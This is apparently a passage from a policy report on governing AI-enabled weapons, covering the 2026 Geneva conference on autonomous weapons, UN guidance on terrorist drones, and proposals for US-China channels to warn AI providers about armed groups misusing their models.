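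The conference met in Geneva from November 16 and did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Decisions require consensus, so a single country can block one. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia considers existing humanitarian law sufficient, while most participating governments think that law was not written with automated targeting in mind.

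On November 21 the members agreed on a compromise. A group of government experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will not decide whether the result is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until the drafting ends.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. The decision is a small advance, because the experts must now produce a text by a deadline. But the same consensus rule applies to the text, and Russia has little reason to ban a type of weapon it has probably already fielded.

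Countries that want a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did this, producing treaties in 1997 and 2008, after talks under the convention disappointed them. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counts 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine or cluster munition treaties. But the United States largely gave up using antipersonnel mines for many years, so a treaty can influence countries that haven't joined it.

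A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have applied to the Yemeni rocket if its crew chose the target. It would more plausibly cover the Russian freelancers' drone swarm, because the drones themselves choose human targets. Armed groups can't join such treaties. Some have signed pledges against landmines through Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, but those pledges appeal mainly to groups that want international respectability.

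### UN guidance on terrorists' drones

The Security Council has dealt more directly with armed groups. In 2017, Resolution 2370 called on states to keep weapons from terrorists and condemned the flow of drones and their components to the Islamic State and al-Qaeda. In December 2023, the council's counter-terrorism committee adopted the Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles, which advise governments on preventing, detecting and disrupting terrorist use of drones. Suggested measures include assessing the threat, regulating drone sales and use, working with manufacturers, and training police to examine recovered aircraft.

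The principles are not binding, and the committee wrote them before general-purpose models could write much useful flight code. Adding hosted AI providers to the list of companies that governments should work with would be a modest and fairly easy update. Many of the states most exposed to drone attacks, in the Sahel for example, lack money and trained staff more than advice, so equipment and forensic training would probably help them more than another document.

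The Houthis hold northern Yemen, so the internationally recognised government cannot regulate drone sales or inspect workshops there. The UN arms embargo and the patrols that enforce it are more relevant. Still, if an opponent recovers one of the cell's rockets, a forensic team trained under a programme of this kind might be able to preserve the flight computer.

### Proposals for US-China cooperation

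Any attempt to limit what armed groups can download needs China's cooperation, because Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models and Chinese factories make most small drones. China has its own export controls but belongs to neither the Missile Technology Control Regime nor the Wassenaar Arrangement. In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. No comparable agreement seems to cover AI help with conventional weapons.

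In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western researchers meeting in Beijing called for red lines on AI, including that no system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. The US and Chinese governments could plausibly agree on that, since neither wants a terrorist to have a biological weapon. Agreeing on limits for guided rockets and drones would be much harder, because both countries' armed forces are eager to use AI for them. Two of Anthropic's cases concern Chinese users who appeared to be doing weapons work for their own military, and a US official would be reluctant to tell China how they were caught.

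A narrower arrangement might cover only armed groups that both the US and Chinese governments oppose. China has suffered from such attacks too. In November 2025, according to the Tajik government, attackers struck from Afghanistan with firearms and a grenade-carrying drone, killing three Chinese workers in Tajikistan. The two countries could designate contacts for urgent warnings and ask their AI companies to act on those warnings, without revealing how either side detects misuse. They would disagree about which groups to include. For example, the United States treats the Houthis as terrorists, while China has been much less willing to confront them.

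If such a channel had existed when Anthropic banned the Yemeni cell, the company could have warned Moonshot AI or another Chinese provider through the US government. The provider might then have recognised the cell when it looked for a replacement, as long as the cell used a hosted service rather than its own copy of an open model.
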